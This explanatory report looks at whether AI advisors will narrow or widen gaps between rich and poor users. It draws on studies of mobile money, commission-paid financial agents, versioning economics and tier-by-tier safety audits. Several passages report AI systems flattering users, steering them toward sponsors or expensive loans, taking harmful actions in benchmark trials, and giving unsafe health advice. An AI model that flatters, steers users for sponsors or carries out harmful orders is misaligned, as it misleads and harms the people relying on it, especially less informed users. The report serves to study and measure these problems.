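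According to NBER's *Home Computers and Human Capital*, the vouchers raised computer ownership by more than 50 percentage points. Children whose families received one did better on tests of computer skills and cognitive ability, but got lower grades in maths, English and Romanian. This shows that giving someone a useful general-purpose technology can make an important outcome worse. In a later review, Malamud (2019) noted that children don't always choose activities that improve their skills, and concluded that parents have an important role in supervising them. The voucher study compared poor families only with other poor families, so it doesn't show whether home computers widened the gap with richer children.

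### Mobile phones and mobile money

Some technologies have helped poor people quickly. Fishermen in the Indian state of Kerala once could not find out, while at sea, what their catch would fetch in each market along the coast. Boats sometimes landed where there were already too many fish and threw some away, while buyers a few miles off went without. Mobile phone service reached different parts of the coast at different times between 1997 and 2001, which let the economist Robert Jensen compare markets before and after its arrival. In *The Digital Provide* (2007), he found that fishermen began calling ahead to choose a market. Prices in neighbouring markets converged and the waste disappeared. Fishermen's profits rose by about 8% and the price of fish fell by about 4%, so customers without phones benefited too.

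Mobile money had broader effects in Kenya. M-PESA, which started in 2007, lets people store money on a basic phone, send it by text message, and exchange it for cash at local shops. In *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs* (2014), Jack and Suri found that households without the service cut their consumption by about 7% after a setback such as an illness or a poor harvest. Households that used it did not have to cut back, mainly because friends and relatives could send help. Suri and Jack later compared places where the number of M-PESA shops had grown quickly with places where it had grown slowly, and estimated in *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money* (2016) that the service had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of Kenyan households, out of poverty. The effects were larger for households headed by women.

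These successes contrast with the online courses partly because the researchers measured different things. Hansen and Reich compared richer people with poorer ones, while the studies in Kerala and Kenya mostly measured whether people became better off than before. A technology can make poor people better off and still help rich people more. But the choice of measure doesn't explain the whole contrast, because the Romanian study also compared poor families with and without the technology, and its results were mixed.

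The benefit a group gets from a technology is roughly *n* × *v*, where *n* is how often its members use it and *v* is how much better each use is than what they would otherwise have done. The gap between rich and poor narrows when *n* × *v* is larger for the poor.

M-PESA had both a high *v* and a high *n* for the poor. The value of each use, *v*, was high because many of them had no bank account and would otherwise have had to carry cash or send it with a bus driver, and *n* was high because sending a text message was easy. The online courses may also have had a high *v* for someone who couldn't afford college, but only if she finished, which took months of free time and a good deal of earlier schooling. Home computers had a high *n*, but *v* depended on whether a child was doing homework or playing games.

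The fishermen also already knew how to catch and sell fish. They lacked only the price in the next market, which they could get with a phone call, and they found out the same day whether it was right. Someone who sends her mother money with M-PESA can likewise call her to check that it arrived. These are only a few well-known cases, and other features could account for the difference, but low demands on the user and quick feedback are plausible explanations for why the phone services did so well.

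### What carries over to AI advisors

AI continues the trend of new technologies arriving faster. Free ChatGPT users got GPT-6 within weeks of the first organisations, and they can ask as many questions as they like. Differences in access to a basic advisor are therefore likely to matter less than differences in use.

Technical skill should matter much less for AI advisors than it did for the early web. Nearly four in ten of Hargittai's participants failed to find a comparison of the candidates' views on abortion, which they could now ask a chatbot for in one sentence. Comin's explanation for the gaps between countries also applies less well, because using a chatbot mostly requires experience with asking questions and sending messages. People who have difficulty reading can speak to it. This ease of use is the best reason to expect AI advisors to resemble mobile money more than online courses.

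However, two of the advantages that Tichenor and colleagues described remain. Educated people start out knowing more, and they have better-informed friends. The woman with the broken car might not mention her credit card to the chatbot, because she doesn't realise it could be a cheaper way to borrow. A good advisor would ask what other credit she has. A weaker one would answer only the question she asked, so she would need to know what to ask next. How much skill a user needs therefore depends on how good the advisor is. A small drop in the quality of free models could do the most harm to people with the least knowledge, even if the drop were the same for all free users. A later section covers experiments on people using AI that test how large this effect is.

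Using AI agents or working with AI on a long project is more like taking an online course. A person who wants an agent to deal with her insurer needs a subscription, online accounts, the right documents and enough confidence to let software act for her. Learning bookkeeping from a chatbot takes months, as it did from an online course, although the chatbot can adapt its explanations and answer questions.

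The history of earlier technologies offers the least guidance on alignment, because their main faults were easy to see. Users noticed when a connection was slow or a call failed, and a fisherman who heard the wrong price would find out at the dock. The user of a flattering or sponsored AI advisor may never discover the fault, because advice is a credence good, meaning one whose quality is hard to judge even after use.

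Poor alignment can also reverse the effect of a usage gap. Research on the digital divide mostly assumes that people who use a technology less are worse off, which in the formula means that *v* is positive. If an advisor steers its users towards expensive loans, *v* can be negative for questions about borrowing, and people who rarely consult it are better off. Suppose a steered answer costs a borrower $50 on average. Someone who asks every month would lose $600 a year, compared with $50 for someone who asks once a year. Sharp and colleagues expect people with fewer alternatives to rely more on AI, so the heaviest losses could fall on its most enthusiastic users. The grades of the Romanian children are a milder precedent, though their parents could see the harm in school reports.

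### Forecasts and how to test them

If free advisors remain competent and honest, poorer people should gain more than richer people from asking short, practical questions, because they have fewer other places to get advice. Researchers could test this by encouraging randomly chosen households across the range of incomes to consult a free chatbot before borrowing money or answering an official letter, and following their bank fees, debts and benefit payments for several years. This prediction would be wrong if poorer households saved no more money than richer ones. A short trial might miss much of the effect, since Suri and Jack found some of the largest benefits of mobile money years after it arrived.

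If chatbots require less skill than the web did, education and age should predict success with a chatbot less well than success with a search engine. A new version of Hargittai's experiment could test this with a larger, lower-income sample. Half the participants would use a search engine and half a free chatbot to solve the same problems, such as comparing two loans or appealing against a refused benefit. The researchers should grade each person's decision as well as the answer on the screen, because a correct answer helps only if the person understands it and acts on it. If the gap between graduates and people who left school early were just as wide among the chatbot users, easier technology would not be enough to close it.

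Earlier technologies suggest that richer users will benefit more than poorer users from AI agents and from AI help on long projects, even if everyone gets the same tools. AI companies or independent researchers could test this by following people who start the same kind of task, such as a month-long course or a disputed insurance claim, and recording what share of each income group finishes. Equal completion rates would be strong evidence against this forecast. Repeating the measurement every year would also help, because Comin and Mestieri's results raise the possibility that gaps in use grow after gaps in access have closed.

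If free advisors are poorly aligned, the forecast is that heavier use will make poorer people worse off, mostly without their noticing. Testing this requires two measurements. The first is whether frequent users of such an advisor pay more for loans, insurance and similar products than people in the same circumstances who use it less. Ideally, researchers would choose at random whom to encourage to use it. The second is whether users can tell that an advisor is poorly aligned. Researchers could give some people an honest advisor and others a sponsored one for several months, without telling them which they have, and then let everyone switch. If users of the sponsored advisor were much more likely to switch, including those with little education, ordinary competition would offer more protection than we would expect from the theory of credence goods.

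## What markets for human advice show about conflicts of interest

Many financial advisors charge their customers little or nothing and earn commissions from the companies whose products they sell. These advisors can gain by recommending an expensive product even when a cheaper one would serve the customer better. Economists have studied the results by sending trained people to pose as customers and by examining advisors' disciplinary records. This research makes finance one of the best-documented cases of bad advice from humans.

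### What advisors told trained visitors

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent people posing as ordinary customers to financial advisors in the Boston area with different portfolios. Some portfolios showed a history of chasing returns, or buying whatever had recently gone up. This costs investors money but benefits advisors because it generates trades. Other portfolios held a lot of company stock, or were already well diversified in index funds, which track a whole market at very low fees. Advisors earned little from either of these, so they had a reason to change both, although only the one with a lot of company stock needed changing.

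The advisors encouraged the visitors who chased returns. They also pushed actively managed funds, which charge higher fees, even on visitors who already held the diversified, low-fee portfolio. Ignorance alone doesn't easily explain mistakes that so often favoured the advisor, though some advisors may have sincerely believed in the funds they sold.

Whether an investment suits a customer is often debatable. The European Commission paid for 1,200 similar visits across 27 countries and classed almost 60% of the advice as unsuitable, but it counted recommendations of shares or mutual funds as too risky, a judgment most economists would dispute. *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013) avoids this problem by studying Indian life insurance, where one common product is plainly a bad deal.

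Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a fixed period, while whole-life and endowment policies combine insurance with savings. A 35-year-old man who wanted cover of 500,000 rupees (about $10,000) could buy a popular endowment policy for 25,186 rupees a year over 16 years. He could instead buy a term policy with the same cover for 2,767 rupees a year and put the remaining 22,419 into government savings certificates paying 8%. His family would then get more money whichever year he died, and if he lived, his savings after 25 years would be worth 50% more than the endowment policy. But the insurance agent would earn many times more commission on a policy with savings than on a term policy.

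The visitors memorised scripts and met agents for about 35 minutes on average. IFMR LEAD, an Indian research organisation, counts 594 visits in Chennai and 229 in Ahmedabad. In pilot visits, the customers said they wanted cover against risk and preferred to save in a bank, and 9% of agents recommended term insurance. In the main experiment, agents told 74% of the customers who needed term insurance to buy only a whole-life policy, and 5% to buy only term insurance. One agent asked a visitor, "You want term: Are you planning on killing yourself?"

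The experiment also tested whether agents went along with customers' mistaken beliefs. Half the visitors said they needed affordable cover, and half said they wanted to save but lacked the discipline. Separately, the researchers randomly assigned each visitor to say they had heard that either term or whole-life insurance might be good for them. Agents were 12 percentage points more likely to include a term policy in their recommendation when a visitor needed affordable cover, and 10 points more likely when a visitor had merely heard that term insurance might be good. Agents therefore gave customers' beliefs about as much weight as their needs, and they usually recommended the term policy in addition to the expensive whole-life policy, not in place of it.

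Agents went along with a customer's hunch even when correcting it would have earned them more. For example, they did this when a customer needed help saving but had heard good things about term insurance. Anagol and colleagues suggest that contradicting customers makes them less likely to buy. If so, the agents had a commercial reason for what AI researchers call sycophancy, and the same incentive can produce both flattery and commercial steering.

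Some agents may not have known that their advice was bad. The official study guide for new agents taught that no other product could replicate whole-life insurance, and the published version of the study, by Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), adds limited product knowledge as a cause. Customers lose the same money whether an agent is biased or misinformed, but if ignorance is part of the problem, changing how agents are paid won't fix all of it.

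### Who gets the worst advice

In another experiment in India, visitors with the same needs told agents either that they were fairly familiar with the types of policy or that they didn't understand them very well. Agents were 10 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendations to the visitors who sounded knowledgeable. This evidence is weak, because the difference was significant only at the 10% level and agents were no more likely to recommend term insurance alone to those visitors.

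*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) examines the disciplinary records of about 1.2 million financial advisors registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015. It counts only the clearer kinds of misconduct, such as regulatory offences and disputes resolved in the customer's favour. About 7% of advisors had a record of such misconduct, and between a quarter and a third of those were repeat offenders. The median settlement was $40,000.

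About half of the advisors who committed misconduct left their firm within a year, and 44% of those who left found another job in the industry within a year. They tended to move to firms that paid less, already employed more advisors with misconduct records, and were less likely to dismiss people for new offences. As a result, advisors with records became concentrated at some firms. About one advisor in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors had a record, compared with more than one in seven at several other firms.

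Misconduct was more common at firms that served retail customers, meaning ordinary households rather than very wealthy people or institutions. The share of advisors with a misconduct record was 3.4 percentage points higher at these firms than at others. Their yearly rate of new cases was also 0.2 percentage points higher, against an average of 0.6%.

Misconduct also varied by county. The yearly rate was 0.19 percentage points lower where the share of college graduates was 10 points higher, and 0.34 points higher where the share of people over 65 was 10 points higher. Once Egan and colleagues controlled for education and age, misconduct rose with income, probably because richer customers have more money to take. Still, counties below the median in both income and education had a rate of 1.07% a year, compared with 0.90% in counties above the median in both.

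Low education therefore predicts bad human advice more reliably than poverty does, and the most attractive customer for an adviser with a conflict of interest is someone with savings and little financial knowledge. This fits Wu and colleagues' flight test, where extra reasoning made chatbots favour the sponsor more with users who seemed well off. However, a poor customer may suffer more from a small loss than a wealthier customer does from a larger one.

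These figures cover only detected misconduct, so they could partly reflect who complains. Egan and colleagues separated cases started by customers from those started by firms or regulators, and found that both kinds were more common at retail firms and in counties with older, less-educated populations. The records also exclude most of the behaviour in the Boston and Indian studies, since recommending an overpriced fund is usually legal.

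### Why customers and rules did not fix it

Anyone in the United States can look up an advisor's disciplinary record for free. Customers who did so could avoid many repeat offenders, who are five times as likely as the average advisor to commit new misconduct. But many customers probably don't know that the records exist or how to read them. Schoar, one of the economists behind the Boston visits, told the US Congress that poorly informed customers also make it harder for honest advisors to compete, because less scrupulous rivals can win business with exaggerated claims.

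Stricter duties didn't reliably prevent misconduct either. US law requires investment advisers to act in their clients' interests, but it used to require brokers only to recommend something suitable. Yet brokers who were also registered as investment advisers had more misconduct than other brokers. The two groups may have served different customers, so this doesn't show that the duty was useless.

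Competition helped somewhat in India. Some visitors told agents they had heard about a policy from a friend, and others said they had heard about it from a rival agent they might buy from. For customers who needed term insurance but leaned towards whole-life, mentioning a rival made agents about 10 percentage points more likely to include a term policy in their recommendation. It had little effect on the advice given to other customers.

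Disclosure produced a less encouraging result. From July 2010, Indian agents had to reveal their commission on one type of policy, which invested the customer's savings in shares. When customers asked about these policies, the share of visits in which agents recommended them fell at once from 80 to 90% to between 40 and 65%. But the agents mostly switched to whole-life policies, which paid high commissions they did not have to disclose, and recommended term insurance no more often than before. Since the rule did change their behaviour, requiring disclosure on every product might have worked better.

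### When the alternative is no advice

Even an advisor with a conflict of interest may do more good than harm, because many people would otherwise do nothing. A magazine writer observed in 1906 that people had to be "clubbed into" buying life insurance, and that a company without agents did no business. In India, agents who recommended whole-life policies to customers seeking cheap cover proposed about 522,000 rupees of cover for 28,000 a year. Those who recommended term insurance proposed 2.3 million rupees of cover for 31,000 a year. The whole-life offer is far worse, but if a man who would not otherwise have bought insurance accepts it and dies, his family gets 522,000 rupees instead of nothing. The benefit is less certain if he lives, because a customer who stops paying within three years may lose everything he has put in. Anagol and colleagues didn't try to measure how many people the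 agents had persuaded to buy any insurance.

Chalmers and Reuter tested the argument on retirement savers in *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?* They studied a retirement plan for employees of Oregon's public universities. The plan at first let new members choose a provider whose brokers gave personal advice, but later withdrew that option. Members who chose brokers tended to have less financial experience. By comparing members who joined before and after the change, Chalmers and Reuter could estimate what people who wanted a broker would do without one.

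Many of them turned to target-date funds, which hold a mix of shares and bonds and reduce risk as retirement approaches. The brokers' clients took about as much risk as they would have in such funds but earned lower returns, partly because broker fees averaged 0.90% a year. Over 30 years, a saver who earned 5.1% a year instead of 6% would end up with about 23% less money.

Biased advice was therefore worse than no advice in this case, but only because people without an advisor had a cheap and sensible default product. Someone who would have kept her savings in cash for 30 years without advice might have done better with the broker. The argument for conflicted advice is strongest where there is no good default, which is common outside retirement saving. A tenant with an eviction notice, for example, has no equivalent of a target-date fund.

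Britain's financial regulator tried to remove the conflict nationwide in January 2013 by banning advisors from taking commissions on new sales of investments to ordinary savers. Advisors had to charge their customers openly instead. Sales moved away from the products that had paid the highest commissions, as the regulator had hoped, but advice became harder to get for people with little money. According to the Financial Advice Market Review, which the government and the regulator published in 2016, the share of advice firms asking for a minimum portfolio of more than £100,000 rose from about 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015.

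The cost of an advisor's time explains much of this "advice gap". A £500 fee takes 10% of £5,000 in savings but only 0.5% of £100,000. Before the ban, commissions on large investments helped cover the cost of advising small savers, who also paid through product charges they rarely noticed. The gap had other causes too. The same reform required better qualifications, and some banks had started to withdraw from advice before it took effect. Still, the British experience suggests that a rule can improve advice while reducing the number of poorer people who get it.

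### From human advisors to AI

Two conditions behind these problems also apply to AI advisors. Users can't easily judge the quality of the advice, and a third party may pay to influence it, as when a company sponsors a chatbot's answers. A free chatbot supported by sponsors is funded much like a commission-paid advisor, and both appear to cost the user nothing.

However, the British trade-off should be milder for AI. A human advisor spends hours on a new client whether the client has £5,000 or £500,000, while one more answer from a chatbot costs its provider very little. Honest advice for people with small savings could therefore be affordable without commissions, although someone still has to pay for the computing.

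AI advice is also far more concentrated than human advice. India had about 2.7 million insurance agents at the time of the study, and a customer who met a bad one could try another. A single AI model may advise many millions of people, so one fault can reach all of them, and asking the same model again is a poor substitute for a second opinion. But its developer can correct the fault for everyone at once, which no regulator could do with that many agents.

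Chatbots are also much easier to test than human agents. The visits in India took roughly 480 hours of conversation, and the researchers still couldn't firmly establish whether agents treated knowledgeable customers better. With a chatbot, they could ask the same question thousands of times in a day, changing only the sentence about the customer's knowledge. Wu and colleagues tested sponsored recommendations in much this way.

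Such tests could miss advice that depends on a user's past conversations, subscription plan or location. Auditors would need accounts that resemble those of real customers, including poorer customers on free plans. They would also have to repeat the tests whenever the provider changed the model or its system prompt.

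## Why cheaper plans may offer worse advice

An AI company has two reasons to give its cheapest plan weaker advice. Better answers cost more to produce, and a very good free plan would leave people with little reason to pay for a better one. The second reason would remain even if computing cost nothing, and economists have studied it since the 1970s.

### How a seller sets the quality of the cheap version

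*Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) analyses a seller who knows what kinds of customers there are but can't tell which kind each customer is, so the seller can only offer several versions and let customers choose.

An example with two kinds of buyers shows how this works. A buyer values a product of quality q at θq, where θ is the amount the buyer would pay for one unit of quality. Low-value buyers have θ_L, and high-value buyers, who make up a share λ of all buyers, have θ_H. Supplying one buyer with quality q costs q²/2, so each additional unit of quality costs more than the last.

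Raising quality slightly above q costs q per unit of added quality. The increase is worth supplying as long as the buyer values it at more than that, so the efficient quality for a buyer who values each unit at θ is q = θ. Buyers with a low θ therefore get a worse product even in a well-functioning market. Mussa and Rosen show that competing sellers would supply these qualities at cost.

A monopolist lowers the cheap version further. It can charge low-value buyers the full value of their version, θ_L q_L. But high-value buyers could choose that version too, and would come out ahead by (θ_H − θ_L)q_L if they did. To keep them on the expensive version, the seller has to leave them at least that much, so it can charge at most θ_H q_H − (θ_H − θ_L)q_L. Its profit per buyer is

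(1 − λ)(θ_L q_L − q_L²/2) + λ[θ_H q_H − (θ_H − θ_L)q_L − q_H²/2].

Raising q_L slightly earns θ_L − q_L more per unit from each low-value buyer and loses θ_H − θ_L on each high-value buyer. Profit is highest where the gains and losses balance, at (1 − λ)(θ_L − q_L) = λ(θ_H − θ_L). This gives

q_L = θ_L − [λ/(1 − λ)](θ_H − θ_L).

High-value buyers still get their efficient quality, θ_H. If the formula gives a negative number, the seller stops serving low-value buyers.

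The last bit of quality in the cheap version is worth barely more to its buyers than it costs the seller to provide, so the seller loses almost nothing by removing it. Removing it also makes the cheap version less tempting to buyers who value quality more, so the seller can charge all of them more for the better version.

Suppose θ_L is 1, θ_H is 1.5 and half of all buyers are high-value. With both versions at their efficient qualities, the seller could charge 1 and 1.75. If it halves the cheap version's quality, it must cut that version's price to 0.5, but it can raise the expensive version's price to 2.0 without improving it. The seller's profit falls by 0.125 on each low-value buyer and rises by 0.25 on each high-value buyer.

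| Share of high-value buyers | θ_H | Quality of cheap version (efficient level is 1) | Price of cheap version | Price of expensive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3% | 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.76 |
| 3% | 20 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 392 |

When only 3% of buyers are high-value, which is about the share of American households that pay for AI, the seller lowers the cheap version's quality by less than 2%, because making the product worse for 97 customers would only let it charge the other three slightly more. The seller would lower quality further if those three valued it twenty times as much as everyone else. Some of an AI company's customers, such as law firms and software companies, probably do value quality far more than other people do, but the company can sell to many of them through separate business contracts.

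θ measures what people will pay, which can be very different from what they need. A tenant facing eviction may have more at stake in a good answer than a consultant polishing a presentation, but if she has $50 in the bank, she counts as a low-value buyer. Mussa and Rosen built their model on differences in taste and expected differences in income to lead to similar conclusions. So even the "efficient" quality in the model can be too low for a poor person with a serious problem.

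### Goods damaged on purpose

In the model above, the worse version is also cheaper to make. But *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) describes manufacturers that deliberately damage some of their output to charge different customers different prices. For instance, Sharp made a lesser version of a DVD player by hiding one of its controls, according to *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007).

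Deneckere and McAfee point out that this may leave everyone better off. In the example with equal numbers of buyers, a seller offering only the expensive version would charge 2.25, and low-value buyers would get nothing. Adding the cheap version lowers the expensive version's price to 2.0, because high-value buyers now have an alternative.

*Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2026) applies this idea to software. In its model, a seller pays once to develop its best version and can then copy or degrade it at no cost. Ideally, everyone would get the best version, since withholding it saves no money. But a monopolist may still give some buyers a degraded version, and it also develops a worse best version than it should.

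AI has features of both economic models. Each answer from a larger AI model costs more to produce, as in Mussa and Rosen's model. But once a company has written an honest system prompt, using it for another million people costs nothing extra, as in Dall'Ara and Sartori's. If a company made its free plan less honest to sell upgrades, the plan would be a damaged good in the strict sense.

McAfee shows that selling a deliberately damaged version of a product is unprofitable when that version is worth the same fraction of the full one to every buyer. The damage has to matter more to the keenest customers than to the others. A limit on how long an AI agent can work meets this condition because it makes the free plan useless to many programmers but hardly matters to someone asking about a rash. Wrong answers about rashes would put off both groups. Companies therefore have a reason to withhold advanced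 features before they lower the quality of everyday answers, and ChatGPT's plans roughly fit that pattern.

### Adding advertising

A free plan has to earn money some other way. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) adds advertising to the versioning model. In this model, a monopolist chooses each plan's quality, price and amount of advertising together. OpenAI offered ChatGPT users this kind of choice in February, when they could avoid ads by buying a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages a day.

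Ji and colleagues assume that ads make an advisor less useful, either because sponsored suggestions suit users less well or because users hold back personal details. They also assume that better answers make ads more valuable, since a model that can identify what someone wants can match ads to it. Google and Microsoft have described using conversations to match ads to users, but Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove their assumption.

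In one of their illustrations, a full load of ads removes 60% of the service's value, and users are spread evenly by how much they would pay for quality. If the company could sell only subscriptions, the bottom half would get nothing useful. Advertising changes the outcome as follows:

| Users, ranked by willingness to pay | What they get with advertising | Compared with subscriptions only |
|---|---|---|
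| Bottom 25% | Nothing useful | No change |
| 25% to 67% | A plan with full advertising | Better off |
| 67% to 85% | A plan with some advertising | Worse off |
| Top 15% | The same ad-free service as before | Worse off |

The top group loses because the plans just below now carry ads, so its subscribers have less reason to downgrade and the company can charge them more. With these numbers, the subscriber keenest on the service pays about 5% more for an identical service.

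In this model, advertising mainly helps people who would pay little and hurts people who would pay a lot. But the result depends on users knowing how good each plan is, including the harm done by ads, and leaving if a plan isn't worth having, so no one in the model can end up worse off than with no advisor. A real user could end up worse off if a sponsored answer led her into a bad loan and she never realised.

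Limits on advertising can help or hurt users. In another example, where full advertising removes 90% of the service's value, limiting ads to 78% of the maximum gave users 55% more total benefit than no limit and 18% more than a complete ban. The limit made the cheaper plans more useful, which also forced the company to offer premium subscribers a better deal. A complete ban would have removed the income that paid for useful service on the cheapest plans. However, whenever some users get nothing useful even with unlimited ads, as in the 60% example, introducing a slight limit reduces users' total benefit. The company earns less from the people who were only just profitable to serve, so it stops serving them.

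In the model, cheaper computing leaves no one worse off. The company improves its answers, shows fewer ads on the middle plans and extends ad-free service to more people. But the plans with the most ads keep all of them, and users who got nothing useful before still get nothing useful. Advertising income can grow because ads beside better answers are worth more; in one calculation, halving the cost of computing raised this income by about 3.6%. Falling costs alone may give poorer users a more capable advisor without making it any less commercial.

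Ji and colleagues also consider what would happen if better answers made ads extremely profitable. In a version with three groups of users, the company eventually gives everyone the same free service, with the highest possible quality and maximum advertising. The gap between rich and poor users would disappear, but only because everyone would have the sponsored advisor.

### Whether companies can sell alignment by the tier

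These models represent quality as a single number. That works fairly well for capability, but there are several reasons to doubt that a company would, or could, sell alignment with the user in the same way.

To begin with, different plans share much of their training. Making the free model more flattering on purpose would therefore take extra work.

Giving free users subtly worse advice would be a poor way to sell upgrades, because customers pay to escape only the faults they notice. A free user who can't tell that her advisor is flattering her has no reason to spend $20 a month to stop it. Visible annoyances such as ads and message limits work much better. Hidden commercial steering is therefore a concern because it earns money directly, which the versioning model doesn't capture.

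A scandal would damage the whole brand as well. If ChatGPT told someone to take a dangerous dose of a drug, few newspaper readers would care which plan the person had.

Finally, companies compete for free users. In a version of Dall'Ara and Sartori's model with rival sellers, any quality that a second firm can supply has to be free. AI answers cost something to produce, so the result doesn't carry over exactly, but it fits the free small models that several companies now offer. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 20% said they would switch to a competitor, which puts pressure on OpenAI to treat its customers well. Another 22% said they would downgrade, which a weaker cheap plan is meant to discourage. The survey was small and hypothetical, so it can't show which pressure is stronger. Competition also pushes companies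 to improve only the qualities that users can see.

A cheaper plan can become less aligned without anyone intending it. A company saves money by using a smaller or older model, cutting reasoning time, or running fewer automatic checks on answers before users see them. Any of these could let more bad advice through. The system prompt can also differ between plans, especially if only one has sponsors. Measurements are needed to show whether this happens in practice.

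### Smaller models, older models and instructions

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models sold at very different prices. The researchers gave each model tools for a simulated workplace and asked it to do plainly wrong things, such as hiding female applicants from a recruiter. Another AI model judged whether it had carried out the harmful action. The median model in the most expensive of four price groups carried it out in 0.17% of trials, compared with 2.5% to 6% in the three cheaper groups.

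Price groups mix companies with very different standards, so it is fairer to compare models from the same family.

| Family | Smaller model | Harmful actions | Larger model | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | mini | 6.4% | standard | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 | Flash-Lite | 2.3% | Pro | 0.0% |
| Sabiá-4 (Brazil) | Sabiazinho-4 | 6.0% | Sabiá-4 | 1.2% |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 42.3% | 235B | 15.3% |
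| Qwen3.5 | 9B | 2.5% | 397B | 0.3% |
| Mistral | Small | 8.0% | Large | 8.4% |

The larger model did better in five of these six families. But the newer Qwen model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did far better than the older one with 235 billion. GPT-5-mini, at 0.05%, also beat the full GPT-4.1. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, took no harmful action in 6,480 trials. So a company can train a small model to behave well, and free users may be better off with a new small model than an old large one.

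The gap between cheap and expensive models may be wider outside English. When models were instructed to behave ethically, the rate of harmful actions in the cheapest group rose from 0.8% in English to 8.4% in Hindi, while the rate in the most expensive group stayed below 0.1% in both. More than half of that rise came from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the differences within price groups were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

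This evidence bears only indirectly on advice. Bonás and colleagues measured whether models refuse when a user orders them to harm other people, and a model could reliably refuse such orders but still flatter the user. In the flight test by Wu and colleagues, larger models in several families were more likely than smaller ones to favour a sponsor.

The system prompt had a larger effect on harmful actions than most differences in model size. Across all 30 models, the rate of harmful actions rose from 2.8% to 13.6% when Bonás and colleagues replaced a system prompt that stressed ethics with a neutral one. A company would save almost nothing by giving only its paying customers the prompt that stresses ethics.

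*SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study of how chatbots handle teenagers' mental health, also found that instructions had large effects. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and its cheaper model, Sonnet 5.5, failed the tests on acute harm about equally often, in 27% and 23% of cases. Adding a prompt written with teenagers in mind cut these rates to 11% and 12%. The same prompt hardly helped Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, which went from 52% to 49%, so good instructions can't always make up for a weaker model.

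### What free and paid users receive

*AI conversation audit* (Scherr, 2026) compared models from ChatGPT's free and paid plans. On one day in March, Scherr generated 1,320 answers to health questions from three OpenAI models: GPT-4o, which free users had until February; GPT-5.2-chat, which replaced it; and GPT-5.2-thinking, the paid flagship.

| Model | Plan | Average words | Reading ease (higher is easier) |
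|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Free until February 2026 | 227 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | Free in March 2026 | 305 | 41.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Paid | 423 | 42.8 |

Answers from the current free and paid models were about equally hard to read. American health authorities recommend a readability score of about 60 to 80 for patient materials, and none of the 1,320 answers scored in that range. The way someone asked affected readability more than the choice between the two newer models. Mentioning a social media influencer in the question lowered the score by nearly 4 points. A patient who struggles with long texts might prefer the free model's answers, which were more than a quarter shorter.

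Scherr also reports that the paid model was colder and more biased, but these results don't show that its advice was worse. He measured warmth with software that scores how positive or negative the words are, and a less cheerful answer about a lump may well be better. He measured bias with another program, which estimated how well each answer matched labels such as "gender bias" and "religion bias". Its six scores were highly correlated (0.86 to 0.98 within the same health topic), so they may all reflect some other feature of the text. The choice of model and the wording of the question together explained only about 3% to 4% of the variation. Scherr warns that the scores don't confirm actual bias.

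The audit did not check whether the answers were correct. Scherr also reached the models through OpenAI's interface for programmers, with his own system prompt, so ChatGPT users might have received different answers. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compared the two routes on a safety test. With web search on, the chat version answered 84.4% of questions correctly and the programmers' version 80.6%. With search off, the chat version did worse. An audit that uses only the programmers' interface could therefore make a plan look better or worse than it is.

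*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) avoided this problem by studying real conversations. The researchers paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their full chat histories, and found 15,555 conversations about health. An AI judge rated the safety of each reply. In one unsafe conversation, ChatGPT recommended diet and exercise to a user whose blood test showed severe anaemia, advice that could have delayed urgent care.

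The judge rated 30% to 41% of conversations with GPT-5-mini as high-risk, depending on the country, compared with 19% to 24% for the full GPT-5. This is among the most direct evidence that people who get a smaller model get worse advice, but users weren't assigned to models at random. ChatGPT used to move free users to a weaker model when they ran out of messages, so heavy users may be overrepresented in the GPT-5-mini group. The study also scored each conversation by its worst reply, which makes long conversations look riskier.

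The gap is much larger than the one in OpenAI's comparison of its August models, where free users got factual errors about 1.2 times as often as subscribers. The two studies looked at different models and counted different faults. Free users may have gained from the newer small model since then. The size of the current gap will remain uncertain until someone repeats the study of donated conversations with GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.2.

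Newer models did not clearly give safer health advice. Among the full-sized models, the share of high-risk conversations rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, for example from 11% to 29% in India. It then fell for GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria, though the data included few conversations with that model. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a controlled audit of mental health conversations, instead found that newer versions generally behaved better than older ones, except for Grok. People may have brought harder questions and longer conversations to the newer models, which would make those models look worse in real use. Serving free users an older model does not always make the advice they get less safe.

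Differences between companies can be larger than differences between model sizes. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested how chatbots respond to people in crisis and measured the share of trials in which a chatbot showed at least five warning signs of harm. The share was between 10% and 23% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, about 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 83% for Grok 4.3. In an earlier study, *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians assessed answers to 222 questions and found problems in 22% of Claude's and 43% of Llama's.

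Someone who can't afford a subscription might gain more from switching to another company's chatbot than from upgrading. However, a company's free chatbot may use a smaller model than the one researchers tested.

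## Advertising and sponsored recommendations in AI answers

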